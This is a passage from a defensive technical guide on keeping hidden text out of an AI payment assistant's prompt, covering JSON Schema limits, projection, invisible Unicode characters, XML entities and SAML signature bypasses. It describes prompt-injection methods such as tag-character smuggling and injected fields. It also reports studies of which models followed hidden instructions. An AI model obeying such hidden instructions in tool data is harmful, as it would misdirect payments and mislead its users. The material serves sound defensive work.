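The validator treats this as one string. JSON Schema has keywords to describe it, such as `contentMediaType` for the format and `contentSchema` for the structure inside, but these are only annotations, which the validator passes to the application without enforcing. Dusseault and colleagues forbid validators to decode such strings by default, partly for security reasons, and even a malformed inner document must not make the outer record invalid. The *Content and Format Assertions Guide* for JSONSchex, one validator, describes an option that turns the checks on. JSONSchex does not recognise `contentSchema` under the older Draft 7.

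The application therefore has to unpack the string. It parses the inner text as strictly as the outer record, because keys can repeat there too, then validates it against a separate closed schema and replaces the string with the resulting object. An XML document inside a JSON string needs an XML parser and its own restrictions. If the model doesn't need the inner record, omitting the field is much less work.

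Ordinary compatibility rules can also create nested records. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, requires a server that returns an array as structured data to also send it as JSON text for older clients, and this text copy needs its own check.

### Limits on values

So far the schema restricts which fields may appear, but five of the six declared values can still be strings of any length. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends setting `additionalProperties` to `false` and using an `enum` for fields with a fixed set of values. That advice concerns the arguments an agent sends to a tool, but the same keywords work on the records the tool returns.

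An `enum` suits a currency code. An invoice number has a regular form, so `pattern` can restrict it. For strings without a regular form, `maxLength` limits the number of characters. Numbers need limits too, because JSON doesn't bound them and the validation rules in JSON Schema (2020) add no bounds by default. `minimum`, `maximum` and their exclusive versions set a range.

`format` is also just an annotation by default, so `"format": "date"` describes what `due_date` should contain but does not necessarily enforce it. A validator may offer enforcement, but must leave it off until someone turns it on, and Dusseault and colleagues acknowledge that existing validators vary widely in how much they check. *Add format validation for JSON SCHEMA*, a MariaDB feature request, was written because the database's validator did not enforce formats such as `email`. A schema that relies on `format` may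 therefore accept a paragraph as a due date.

A pattern of digits and hyphens works in any validator, but it accepts impossible dates such as 2026-99-99. Ordinary code can reject these when it converts the string to a date. Even an enforced format may leave room for prose. The path of a valid web address, for instance, can contain a sentence with hyphens between the words.

These limits let us calculate how much free text the invoice can carry. Suppose the payment assistant rejects any record above 65,536 bytes. In canonical form, the six fields take up 89 bytes when the strings are empty and the amount has one digit. That leaves room for 65,447 plain English characters, which take one byte each.

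Closing the schema does not change that number. It removes the undeclared fields, but the sender can put the same 65,447 characters in `memo`. The reduction comes from limits such as these:

| Field | Limit | Characters of free text left |
|---|---|---|
| `invoice_id` | `INV-` and four to eight digits | 0 |
| `supplier.name` | At most 60 characters | 60 |
| `amount` | Above 0, at most 50,000 | 0 |
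| `currency` | EUR, GBP or USD | 0 |
| `due_date` | Digits and hyphens in date form | 0 |
| `memo` | At most 140 characters | 140 |

That leaves 200 characters, about 0.3% of the original amount, although the sender can still choose a few digits in the restricted fields. If the assistant looked up the supplier's name in the company's own records instead of taking it from the invoice, only the memo's 140 characters would remain. An array of a hundred line items with 80-character descriptions would add 8,000 characters, and without `maxItems` only the size of the record limits the total.

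A sentence or two fits in 140 characters. The memo in the example is 52 characters long, including the placeholder, so it passes every check in the table. The false amount from the first version of the invoice, 18400.00, also falls within the range for `amount`.

### Rejecting the record or dropping the field

Validation never changes a record. Dusseault and colleagues forbid keywords to modify the input, so a validator can only accept or reject it and return notes about it. Removing a field is the job of projection, which ordinary code can do in a few lines:

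```python
def project(invoice):
    return {
        "invoice_id": invoice["invoice_id"],
        "supplier": {"name": invoice["supplier"]["name"]},
        "amount": invoice["amount"],
        "currency": invoice["currency"],
        "due_date": invoice["due_date"],
        "memo": invoice["memo"],
    }
```

The line for `supplier` builds a new inner object. The shorter `"supplier": invoice["supplier"]` would copy the whole object, including `remark`, which is the same mistake as closing only the top level of a schema.

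Web developers know an older form of this problem as over-posting or mass assignment. Suppose a site lets users change their display name, and its code copies every submitted field into the user's database entry. A user who adds a field such as `role` with the value `admin` may become an administrator. The standard remedy is also a list of permitted fields. Over-posting works only if the attacker guesses a field name that the program recognises, whereas text aimed at a model can be put in a field with any name.

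A team combining the two steps can first validate the received record against the closed schema and reject it if it contains an undeclared field. Or it can project first, which removes undeclared fields, and then validate the result. Both approaches keep `processing_note` and `remark` out of the prompt.

Dropping unknown fields is also risky, because an unknown field may change the meaning of the known ones. If the platform starts to mark withdrawn invoices with `"cancelled": true` and the assistant drops that field, it will prepare payments that nobody owes. Rejecting invoices with unknown fields avoids this, but it can hold up payments, as it does with repeated keys. If the platform adds one harmless field to every invoice, all payments stop.

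A rejected invoice soon leads to a complaint or an alert, whereas a team that silently drops fields may never learn that someone tried to send hidden text. The team can avoid most of this disadvantage by counting and logging the dropped fields. AWS recommends an alarm on the rate of validation failures, since a rise can indicate either an attack or a faulty configuration. The same alarm can also cover the number of dropped fields.

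Error messages for rejected input need care because they can repeat the sender's text. Dusseault and colleagues give the sample message "Additional property 'z' found but was invalid", where 'z' is a name the sender chose. If the agent's software returns tool errors to the model, as much of it does so that the model can try again, an instruction written as a field name can reach the model in the error message. Removing the message but keeping the error's location doesn't help, because the location is a path that ends with the same name. Some validators also print the rejected value.

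AWS advises returning only the failure category to the agent, because detailed errors can reveal how a system works. This also keeps rejected text out of the prompt. The model should get a fixed sentence such as "The invoice failed validation", and the details should go to the log and, where appropriate, to the platform that sent the record.

For payments, rejecting an invoice that contains an unlisted field is the better default. The assistant can set that invoice aside for a person to examine and continue with the others, so a false alarm delays only one payment. For a system that summarises news feeds, dropping the unlisted field and logging it makes more sense, because a missing field does less harm and readers would notice if the system stopped working every time a publisher added a new field.

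### Tolerance, strictness and versions

Many network engineers would object to rejecting a record over one unfamiliar field. Postel's principle, which appeared in the 1980 Internet Protocol specification, is that software should be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior". A tolerant receiver keeps working despite small faults and lets other people improve their software on their own schedule. I-JSON's advice to ignore unknown fields follows similar reasoning.

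Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413) that when receivers accept faulty input, the faults spread over time and new software has to accept them too. Their example comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Some servers broke off the connection if a client's first message ended with an empty extension, and these servers were so common that every client had to work around the bug. Thomson and Schinazi recommend "virtuous intolerance", in which software fails visibly on input that the specification does not cover, so that somebody fixes the cause.

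They acknowledge that their advice assumes people can update their software, and that it had broad but not unanimous support on the board that published it. They also distinguish tolerance of faults from planned extension. If a specification defines in advance how receivers should treat new fields, a new field is not a fault, and ignoring it follows the rules.

For AI systems, this makes the two positions more compatible than they first appear. A model reads whatever is in its prompt, so ignoring a field means removing it before the model sees it. A team that has agreed to ignore unknown fields can do so through projection, but would break that rule by passing them to the model.

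Thomson and Schinazi also describe a compromise from BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routes for traffic. The original rule required a network to reset its connection after any invalid update. Many operators considered this too drastic and instead treated the affected route as withdrawn. A later standard defined a precise response to each type of error. A payment system can do the same. For example, it can reject any unknown field inside `supplier`, but drop and log a few extra fields that the platform has announced and the model doesn't need.

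Schema versions remove much of the remaining conflict. The platform puts a version number in each record, and the assistant keeps one closed schema per version. Suppose the platform wants to add a purchase order number:

1. The platform announces version 2 and describes the new field.
2. The payment team decides whether the model needs it. If so, the team adds `purchase_order` to a second closed schema, with a pattern that permits only digits, and to the projection code.
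3. The assistant tests the new schema on copies of real records and logs failures without acting on them.
4. For a fixed period, the assistant accepts both versions and rejects any other number.
5. The team deletes the schema for version 1.

The last step matters for security because the sender chooses the version number. If version 1 has no length limit on `memo`, an attacker can avoid the limit by labelling a new record as version 1. During the overlap, tools that compare two schemas can show whether version 2 accepts anything the team did not intend. According to Attouche and colleagues, the known comparison methods handle only the older keywords, so a schema with `unevaluatedProperties` has to be rewritten with their method first.

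Without such a process, a schema gradually stops describing its records accurately. A closed schema exposes added fields immediately. If a routine update adds customer notes to every response, the first record with the new field fails validation. But the schema does not expose a change in how people use an existing field. If suppliers used to choose the memo from a menu and can now type their own, the new memos still pass validation as short strings.

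In the example, the assistant rejects the resent invoice because of its two undeclared fields. The platform finds that neither belongs to the agreed version, removes them and sends the invoice again:

```text
{"amount":1840,"currency":"EUR","due_date":"2026-11-16",
"invoice_id":"INV-2041",
"memo":"Paper delivery, October. [INSTRUCTION-LIKE SENTENCE]",
"supplier":{"name":"Northfield Paper Ltd[INVISIBLE CHARACTERS]"}}
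```

This version passes. The visible part of the supplier's name uses 20 of the 60 characters the schema allows, which leaves room for 40 more that the clerk cannot see.

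## Invisible and look-alike characters inside permitted strings

The schema limits the length of the supplier's name but does not restrict which characters it contains.

Unicode, the standard computers use to encode text, gives every character a number called a code point. Programmers write it in hexadecimal after "U+", so the letter A is U+0041. There are 1,114,112 possible code points, of which about 155,000 had assigned characters in 2024 (Bray and Hoffman, 2025, *Unicode Character Repertoire Subsets*). Some of these characters have no visible shape and only affect how software joins, orders or styles neighbouring characters.

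Suppose the concealed part of the name consists of 40 tag characters, one of the invisible kinds described below. The length of the name then depends on what a program counts:

| What the program counts | Visible name alone | Name with 40 tag characters |
|---|---|---|
| Characters on screen | 20 | 20 |
| Code points | 20 | 60 |
| UTF-16 code units | 20 | 100 |
| UTF-8 bytes | 20 | 180 |

JSON Schema's `maxLength` counts code points, so this name just fits the limit of 60.

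A program called a tokenizer splits the stored string into tokens before the model receives it. As *Broken-Token* (2025) explains, a common type of tokenizer starts from single bytes and merges the pairs that occur most often in a large body of text. Common words become one or two tokens, while a single rare character takes several. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4's tokenizer uses four tokens for 92% of the invisible characters known as variation selectors. Forty of them would add about 160 tokens to a name that needs only a few. *Broken-Token* proposes treating an unusually low number of characters per token as a warning sign of disguised text.

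### What to look for

| Kind | Code points | Ordinary use | Risk in a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | U+200B to U+200D, U+2060, U+FEFF | Joining or separating letters, allowing line breaks | Hide text or split a word that a filter looks for |
| Direction controls | U+202A to U+202E, U+2066 to U+2069 | Mixing Arabic or Hebrew with Latin text | Text appears in a different order from the stored one |
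| Tag characters | U+E0000 to U+E007F | A few flag emoji | Mirror the letters, digits and punctuation of ASCII, so they can hold whole sentences |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00 to U+FE0F, U+E0100 to U+E01EF | Choosing between forms of a symbol, such as a plain or coloured tick | Have no visible effect after an ordinary letter |
| Look-alike letters | Cyrillic U+0430, which resembles Latin a | Writing other languages | A false name looks like a familiar one |

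Whether a character is invisible depends partly on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested the 235 code points in Unicode's Control and Format categories in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. Only 130 were invisible in all three. The others displayed a symbol or changed the layout.

A filter that removes only the Format category also misses variation selectors, which Unicode classifies as marks. It is better to filter on the Unicode property `Default_Ignorable_Code_Point`, which covers all the invisible characters in the table. It doesn't cover look-alike letters, because they are ordinary visible characters.

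### Whether models read and follow invisible text

Several groups have tested this since 2025, with very different results. FireTail, a security company, tried tag characters on six chatbots. According to Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini*, they worked on Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, while ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot cleaned their input. FireTail reported the flaw to Google in September 2025 and received a "no action" reply, according to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*. FireTail's *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026) describes a later test with text hidden behind an emoji. This worked on Gemini and, at the second attempt, on Grok, but failed on the products from Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic. FireTail gave no success rates.

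In a larger and more controlled experiment, *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) used either zero-width or tag characters to hide an instruction in simple trivia questions. The instruction told the model to give a particular wrong answer. He graded 8,308 replies from five models: GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. He also varied whether the model could run Python code and whether the system prompt contained a hint about the hidden text.

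Without code execution or hints, no model followed the hidden instruction in more than 1.1% of trials. With code execution but no hints, the rate was between 0% and 11%. With both, it reached 98–100% in the worst combinations, because a model could write a short program to decode the characters. GPT-5.2 mostly decoded zero-width characters, while Claude Opus 4 was better at decoding Unicode tag characters.

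An invoice's author can't change the system prompt, so the low figures are closer to the payment assistant's situation. But a supplier who controls both the name and the memo could still try to put a hint in the memo. The assistant also doesn't need to run code, and removing that ability would take away the most effective way to decode such text.

Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, found much higher rates with tag characters. They hid an instruction in an assignment telling the chatbot to end its reply with a fixed phrase, so that teachers could detect students who pasted the assignment in. They tested each model twelve times. Claude 3 to 4, several Gemini versions, Grok 4 Fast and the GPT-4 family complied every time, while the GPT-5 series, Llama 3 and 4, and Mistral Large never did. The ratings also draw on disclosures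 by vendors and other researchers. In most of the failures, the characters probably never reached the model.

In a follow-up in August 2026, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each complied in all six trials. When the user told the model to ignore any instructions in the pasted text, no model complied more than once. GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to the hidden text. Claude Opus 5 read it, refused to act on it and warned the user that it was there.

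Differences in version, interface or wording could explain why the results for Claude conflict with FireTail's. Aiersilan and colleagues also put the hidden text in the user's own message, whereas an invoice usually arrives as a tool result, which models learn to trust less. Their rates therefore can't predict how often hidden text in an invoice would succeed. But the rates change from one model version to the next, which is a good reason to remove the characters in ordinary code. JSON was among the formats that preserved the hidden text exactly, so the characters won't disappear in transit.

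### Normalisation

Canonical form does not include Unicode normalisation, so the assistant has to apply it separately. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four forms, of which NFC and NFKC matter most here.

NFC combines a letter and a separate accent into one character where Unicode has one for the pair. For example, C followed by a combining cedilla becomes Ç, which looks the same but is one code point instead of two. NFKC does this too, and also replaces characters that differ mainly in style from ordinary ones. For example, the single-code-point ligature ﬁ becomes the two letters f and i.

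NFKC can change the meaning of a record, as when it turns the quantity "2¼" into "21⁄4", which a reader or a model may take for twenty-one quarters. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", so NFC is the safer choice for names and memos. NFKC suits fields with a narrow set of characters, such as product codes.

Neither form removes zero-width characters, direction controls, tag characters or variation selectors. They also leave a Cyrillic а unchanged, because Unicode treats it as a different letter from the Latin one. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, therefore cleans text using normalisation, a separate table of look-alikes and a step that deletes every character in Unicode's Format category.

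### What RFC 9839 excludes

*Unicode Character Repertoire Subsets* is also RFC 9839, an IETF standard from August 2025. It gives names to three sets of code points, so that the designers of a data format can say exactly which text they accept:

| Subset | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Unicode Scalars | Surrogates |
| XML Characters | Surrogates, the older control codes below U+0020, U+FFFE and U+FFFF |
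| Unicode Assignables | All surrogates, noncharacters and older control codes |

Even the strictest subset, Unicode Assignables, admits every kind of character in the earlier table. Its ranges include U+200B, U+202E, U+FE0F and the whole tag block. In the standard, Bray and Hoffman use "problematic code points" for those that can never represent useful text, so the term does not cover hidden-text characters such as the zero-width joiner, which is useful in many languages.

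The standard is still worth applying. I-JSON already excludes surrogates and noncharacters but allows the older control codes, according to a table by Bray (2025). Unicode Assignables excludes those too. For text that people will read, Bray and Hoffman recommend considering PRECIS, an older IETF framework with stricter rules. Bray calls the new standard "simpler and dumber than PRECIS".

### Permitted and forbidden characters

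A filter can use a list of forbidden characters or a list of permitted ones. Zscaler's *Output Sanitization* describes a forbidden list in a working product, a server that gives AI agents access to the company's network security tools. The server strips forbidden characters from every string in every tool result, including zero-width characters, direction controls, and all code points that are unassigned, private-use or in the Format category.

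The list doesn't mention variation selectors, and none of its categories includes them, so a filter built exactly to the description would let them through. The filter would also leave a record's keys unfiltered. This is harmless with a closed schema, which fixes the keys in advance, but without one a sender can put hidden characters in a key.

A permitted list avoids the first problem because it rejects any character its author did not think of, including those that Unicode adds later. Each field can have its own list. The schema already restricts `currency` and `due_date` tightly enough. `supplier.name` needs letters, digits, spaces and some punctuation, and `memo` needs a little more.

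If a company's suppliers all use the Latin alphabet, a Latin-only list of permitted characters also removes Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes. Other companies need another test. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) sets out ways to detect names that mix scripts or resemble each other. UnicodeFYI's *Unicode Security Overview* outlines one method, which replaces each character with a standard look-alike and compares the results. If a new supplier's name matches an existing one after this step but not before, a person should examine it.

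Models are not a reliable substitute for the test. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models read many look-alikes as the original characters, but that most failed to recognise one for the digit 7 that people can read easily. A clerk and a model could therefore read the same number in an invoice memo differently.

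### Joiners in Persian, Indic scripts and emoji

Removing every invisible character damages legitimate text. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) in the middle and "names of" without it. The Malayalam word for eyewitness is misspelt if the same character is missing. In Sinhala, the name Sri Lanka needs a zero-width joiner (U+200D) to display correctly. Many emoji also need joiners, and without them a family emoji can appear as separate people.

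Zscaler's filter removes both joiners, so it would damage such text in any field it cleans. Graves warns against this and suggests targeting the specific characters that hidden messages use. Targeting them helps with tag characters, but his experiment also hid text with the non-joiner, which Persian needs.

The Unicode Consortium's solution is to allow joiners only where they affect the writing. Roughly, a non-joiner may stand between two letters that would otherwise connect, and either a joiner or a non-joiner may follow the sign that suppresses a vowel in many Indic scripts. If the filter removes all other invisible characters, these rules prevent long invisible runs, since each joiner needs visible letters around it. The rules are for identifiers, so they don't cover emoji.

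For the invoice, the simplest policy is to ban joiners in names written in Latin letters and apply the Unicode rules to names in Persian or Sinhala. A service that summarises customer reviews can't restrict its text so easily. It may have to accept emoji only from a list of known sequences, or remove them all and lose some of the meaning.

### The order of the checks

These checks work reliably only in a certain order:

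1. **Decode the escapes.** A search of the raw text misses a zero-width space written as `\u200b`, which the parser then turns into the invisible character.
2. **Normalise.** Under NFKC, a wide slash (U+FF0F) becomes an ordinary one, as UnicodeFYI's *The Unicode Odyssey* points out. If a filter bans slashes before normalisation, the wide slash passes and then turns into the banned character.
3. **Check the characters.** If this step removes any, the software has to normalise again, because a letter and its accent may now be next to each other.
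4. **Check length and pattern.** The ligature ﬃ is one code point but becomes three letters under NFKC. A string of 60 such ligatures would pass a limit of 60 and then grow to 180 letters.

Removing characters after a filter has run is particularly risky. If a sender puts a zero-width space inside a blocked web address, the address passes the filter, and a later step that removes the space restores the address. Bray and Hoffman call the silent deletion of malformed text a known security risk and prefer an error or a visible replacement character. An assistant that removes characters should log the change and run all further checks on the result.

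The following function cleans `supplier.name` after the parser has decoded the escapes. Python's standard library can't look up `Default_Ignorable_Code_Point`, so the code lists the main ranges:

```python
import re
import unicodedata

INVISIBLE = re.compile(
    "[\u00AD\u061C\u200B-\u200F\u202A-\u202E\u2060-\u206F"
    "\uFE00-\uFE0F\uFEFF\U000E0000-\U000E0FFF]")
PERMITTED = re.compile(r"[A-Za-zÀ-ÖØ-öø-ÿ0-9 .,&'()/-]{1,60}")

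def clean_name(received):
    text = unicodedata.normalize("NFC", received)
    visible = INVISIBLE.sub("", text)
    name = unicodedata.normalize("NFC", visible)
    if not PERMITTED.fullmatch(name):
        raise ValueError("supplier name not permitted")
    return name, len(text) - len(visible)
```

If the first list omits an invisible character, the second list rejects any name that contains it. The permitted letters cover most Western European names but don't include the Polish Ł, for example, so a company with Polish suppliers would have to extend the list. The function also repeats the length check, because the schema validator ran before the function removed any characters.

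The function removes 40 of the name's 60 code points and reports how many it removed. The assistant records the change and compares the cleaned name with the company's list of suppliers, where it finds Northfield Paper Ltd. A stricter team could reject the invoice, since tag characters do not normally belong in a company name. Cleaning is defensible here because the company has an independent record of the correct name. The comparison would also expose "Northfie1d", which has the digit 1 in place of the letter l but contains only permitted characters.

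The memo has no independent record to compare it with. Its instruction-like sentence consists of ordinary letters and punctuation, so it passes the character check unchanged.

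## XML: comments, entities, attributes and wildcards

Suppose the supplier platform also offers its invoices in XML. XML has many more places for text than JSON, and this version of the invoice uses nine of them. The placeholders in capitals name each place:

```xml
<?xml version="1.0"?>
<!DOCTYPE invoice [
  <!ENTITY terms " TEXT IN ENTITY">
  <!ENTITY notes SYSTEM "notes.txt">
]>
<?display TEXT IN PROCESSING INSTRUCTION?>
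<invoice xmlns:x="urn:platform:TEXT-IN-NAMESPACE">
  <!-- TEXT IN COMMENT -->
  <invoice_id>INV-2041</invoice_id>
  TEXT BETWEEN ELEMENTS
  <supplier remark="TEXT IN ATTRIBUTE">
    <name>Northfield Paper Ltd</name>
  </supplier>
  <amount>1840.00</amount>
  <currency>EUR</currency>
  <due_date>2026-11-16</due_date>
  <memo>Paper delivery, October.&terms;&notes;<![CDATA[ TEXT IN CDATA]]></memo>
  <x:processing_note>TEXT IN FOREIGN ELEMENT</x:processing_note>
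</invoice>
```

The document type declaration (DTD) at the top defines entities, named pieces of text. The parser replaces `&terms;` with text from the DTD and may fetch a file to replace `&notes;`. A processing instruction gives one particular program information, such as which stylesheet to use. An attribute is a name and a value inside a start tag. In a CDATA section, angle brackets and ampersands need no escaping. A namespace is an identifier that distinguishes one organisation's element names from another's. The prefix `x:` puts `processing_note` in the platform's namespace.

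| Place | After parsing | Closed schema | Raw file in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Kept or dropped, depending on the library | Ignores it | Model reads it |
| Processing instruction | Kept or dropped, depending on the library | Ignores it | Model reads it |
| Namespace declaration | Usually kept | Ignores it | Model reads it |
| Undeclared attribute | Kept | Rejects it | Model reads it |
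| Element from a foreign namespace | Kept | Rejects it | Model reads it |
| Text between elements | Kept | Rejects it | Model reads it |
| CDATA section | Becomes ordinary text | Checks it as part of the value | Model reads it |
| Entity defined in the file | Its text replaces each reference | Checks the inserted text | Model reads the definition |
| External file | Its text replaces each reference, if the parser fetches it | Checks the inserted text | Model reads only the file name |

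The last two rows have no counterpart in JSON. If nothing in the invoice refers to `terms`, its text disappears during parsing but is still in the raw file. With the external file, the parser adds text that was not in the received bytes.

### Where a schema is closed

Gao, Sperberg-McQueen and Thompson (2011), in *W3C XML Schema Definition Language (XSD) 1.1 Part 1*, describe the schema language of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Unlike JSON Schema, XML Schema is closed unless the author opens it:

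```xml
<xs:schema xmlns:xs="http://www.w3.org/2001/XMLSchema">
  <xs:element name="invoice">
    <xs:complexType>
      <xs:sequence>
        <xs:element name="invoice_id" type="xs:string"/>
        <xs:element name="supplier">
          <xs:complexType>
            <xs:sequence>
              <xs:element name="name" type="xs:string"/>
            </xs:sequence>
          </xs:complexType>
        </xs:element>
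        <xs:element name="amount" type="xs:decimal"/>
        <xs:element name="currency" type="xs:string"/>
        <xs:element name="due_date" type="xs:date"/>
        <xs:element name="memo" type="xs:string"/>
      </xs:sequence>
    </xs:complexType>
  </xs:element>
</xs:schema>
```

Each element must appear exactly once and in this order. A second `amount` therefore fails validation, whereas a JSON parser may drop a repeated key before the validator runs. The type `xs:date` rejects impossible dates such as 2026-99-99, but `xs:string` accepts text of any length, so the schema still needs length limits and patterns.

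The validator rejects the invoice because of the `remark` attribute, `x:processing_note` and the text between elements. If the platform removed only those three items, the invoice would pass validation with the other six still in it.

Even a closed schema leaves two less obvious places for text. XML Schema permits four special attributes on any element, and one of them, `xsi:schemaLocation`, gives a suggested location for a schema. A sender can hide text there, and some validators will fetch whatever schema it points to. The assistant should use its own copy of the schema and ignore the suggested location.

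The other place is the namespace prefix, which the sender also chooses. If the invoice elements belong to a namespace, a validator treats `x:invoice` and `some-much-longer-name:invoice` as the same element when both prefixes stand for that namespace, but a model reads the longer name as words.

RELAX NG, another schema language, has a compact notation that is easier to check by eye:

```text
element invoice {
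  element invoice_id { text },
  element supplier { element name { text } },
  element amount { xsd:decimal },
  element currency { text },
  element due_date { xsd:date },
  element memo { text }
}
```

It rejects undeclared content in the same places and also ignores comments, processing instructions and namespace declarations. It makes no exception for `xsi:schemaLocation`, so that attribute fails validation unless the schema declares it.

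### Wildcards and default attributes

Authors of shared schemas often leave room for extensions. In XML Schema, `xs:any` admits elements that the schema does not name, and `xs:anyAttribute` does the same for attributes. This line, placed after `memo`, lets `x:processing_note` through:

```xml
<xs:any namespace="##other" processContents="lax"
        minOccurs="0" maxOccurs="unbounded"/>
```

The value `##other` admits any namespace except the schema's own. The `processContents` setting determines how closely the validator looks at what it admits:

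| Setting | Element the validator has a declaration for | Element it has no declaration for |
|---|---|---|
| `strict` | Must be valid | Fails |
| `lax` | Must be valid | Passes |
| `skip` | Passes unchecked | Passes |

According to a pocket reference on Safari Books Online, `strict` is the default. ZVON's *XML Schema and Relax NG Tutorial* explains that under `skip`, the admitted content only has to be well-formed. The intermediate setting, `lax`, offers little protection against a hostile sender, who can invent a namespace for which the validator has no declarations.

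RELAX NG has no such settings. A schema author who wants to allow unlisted elements or attributes has to write out what they may contain. For example, `element * { text }` allows an element with any name to contain text, but no attributes or child elements.

A payment team can't simply delete the wildcards from an industry standard that its suppliers use, but it can validate input against the standard and then against a narrower schema of its own, or copy only the elements it needs.

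Schemas can also add content. If a schema declares an attribute `priority` with the default value `normal`, the validator supplies `priority="normal"` wherever the sender left it out. This is harmless when the payment team wrote the schema. But a DTD can set defaults too, and the sender chooses them when the DTD arrives inside the invoice. Parsers that do not validate may skip a DTD stored in a separate file, so two programs can end up with different attributes for the same invoice.

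### Refusing DTDs and external files

An external entity can point to a file on the assistant's machine or to an address inside the company's network. The parser copies the contents into the memo, the model reads them, and they may end up in a reply to the sender. This is an XML external entity (XXE) attack.

Entities can also multiply text. If the first entity is a three-letter word and each of the next nine consists of ten references to the one before, the last expands to 10<sup>9</sup> copies of the word, or three billion characters, from a file of less than a kilobyte. This attack, called Billion Laughs, is meant to exhaust the computer's memory. A smaller version could flood a prompt, since three such steps turn a 100-character sentence into 100,000 characters. The assistant's 65,536-byte limit per record would not prevent this, because it applies to the file before expansion.

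The *XML External Entity Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, says the safest remedy is to disable DTDs completely. This also stops Billion Laughs. Invoices lose nothing, because the five built-in entities, such as `&amp;` for an ampersand, and numeric character references work without a DTD.

Some older formats require a DTD. For these, OWASP's *XML External Entity (XXE) Processing* recommends using a fixed local copy and refusing any DTD inside the document. The parser should not fetch external entities and should cap the total size of expanded text. The settings differ between parsers, and Android Developers, Google's documentation site, advises switching to another library if the current one has no safe configuration.

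Turning off DTDs does not disable XInclude, a separate mechanism that uses an ordinary-looking element to pull in another file. Many parsers process XInclude only if it is turned on, and a system that reads invoices from strangers should leave it off.

### What Canonical XML keeps

Canonical XML defines a canonical form for XML, as RFC 8785 does for JSON. *Canonical XML Version 1.0* (Boyer, 2001) set out the method, and *Canonical XML 1.1* (Boyer and Marcy, 2007) revised the rules for extracting part of a document. W3C adopted version 1.1 as a standard in May 2008. It published a simpler successor, *Canonical XML 2.0*, only as an informative note, and the working group never tested whether different implementations agreed.

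The method starts with a parser, which resolves entities and turns CDATA sections into ordinary text. The software then writes out the resulting tree by fixed rules:

| In the received file | In canonical form |
|---|---|
| Comments | Left out, unless the caller requests them |
| Processing instructions | Kept |
| CDATA sections | Ordinary text, with special characters escaped |
| Entity references | The text they stand for, including text from external files |
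| DTD | Left out, but its default attributes stay |
| Attributes | Kept and sorted |
| Namespace declarations | Kept, except repetitions |
| Undeclared elements, text between elements | Kept |
| Spaces and line breaks inside the main element | Kept |

In one of Boyer and Marcy's examples, a DTD defines one entity as "Hello" and takes another from the file `world.txt`. The canonical form contains "Hello, world!" but no DTD, so a later reader can't tell that "world" came from a separate file. In another example, an element with no `attr` attribute gains `attr="default"` from a DTD that the canonical form also omits.

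Spaces and line breaks can also help someone hide text. A memo with a hundred blank lines in the middle keeps them all, so the clerk may see only the text above them.

*Exclusive XML Canonicalization, Version 1.0* (Boyer, Eastlake and Reagle, 2004) changed the treatment of namespaces because messages often travel inside other messages. Suppose a platform signs an invoice and a gateway then wraps it in an envelope that declares its own namespaces. When the receiver extracts the invoice, Canonical XML copies the envelope's declarations into it, and the signature no longer matches. The exclusive variant writes a namespace declaration only where an element or attribute name uses it.

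This removes text hidden in unused declarations. In the example, however, `x:processing_note` uses the declaration on `invoice`, so the exclusive variant only moves the declaration to `x:processing_note`. Both variants treat comments, processing instructions, entities and undeclared elements the same way.

Canonical form removes only one of the nine concealed items, the comment. If the parser accepted the DTD, canonicalization also writes the text of the entities and the external file into the memo. The model still receives nearly all of the hidden text, so the assistant still needs projection.

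### Login flaws in 2018 and 2025

SAML, a standard for logging in to many services with one account, shows what can go wrong when software reads an XML document more than once. An identity provider checks who the user is and signs a short XML statement naming the user. The user's browser sends the statement to another service, which verifies the signature and logs in the person named. Because the statement passes through the browser, the user can alter it, and only the signature check keeps the service from accepting the altered version.

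In February 2018, Duo Security's *Duo Finds SAML Vulnerabilities Affecting Multiple Implementations* described a flaw in six products. The signature covered the canonical form without comments, so adding a comment did not invalidate the signature. But when the login code read the user's name, some XML libraries returned only the text before the comment. A user whose account name began with someone else's full account name could insert a comment after that part and log in as the other person.

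Duo Security suggested several fixes. Libraries could return the full text of an element, or both sides could switch to a canonical form that includes comments. A service could also verify the signature and then take the user's name from the canonicalised document instead of the original. This last option is the most general because the login code then reads what the signature covered.

An invoice can fail in the same way:

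```xml
<amount>1840<!-- -->0.00</amount>
```

A library that stops at the comment reads 1840, and one that ignores the comment reads 18400.00.

Comments can also add unsigned text to signed records that an AI system reads. A component between the platform and the assistant can add a comment to a signed invoice, and the signature will still verify if it was computed over the canonical form without comments, as most are. If the assistant then puts the received file in the prompt, the model reads the added comment.

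In November 2024, researchers found another way past the signature check in ruby-saml, a widely used library that was also among the six products in 2018. To create an XML signature, the sender computes a hash of the statement, puts it in a small block, and signs the block. The receiver has to check both that the signature matches the block and that the hash in the block matches the statement.

According to GitHub's *Sign in as anyone*, ruby-saml used two XML parsers when verifying logins, and a crafted document could make each parser find a different signature. One check then confirmed a genuine signature on a genuine block, while the other compared a forged statement with an unsigned hash. Both checks passed even though they relied on different signatures, so anyone with a single valid signature from the organisation could log in as any of its users.

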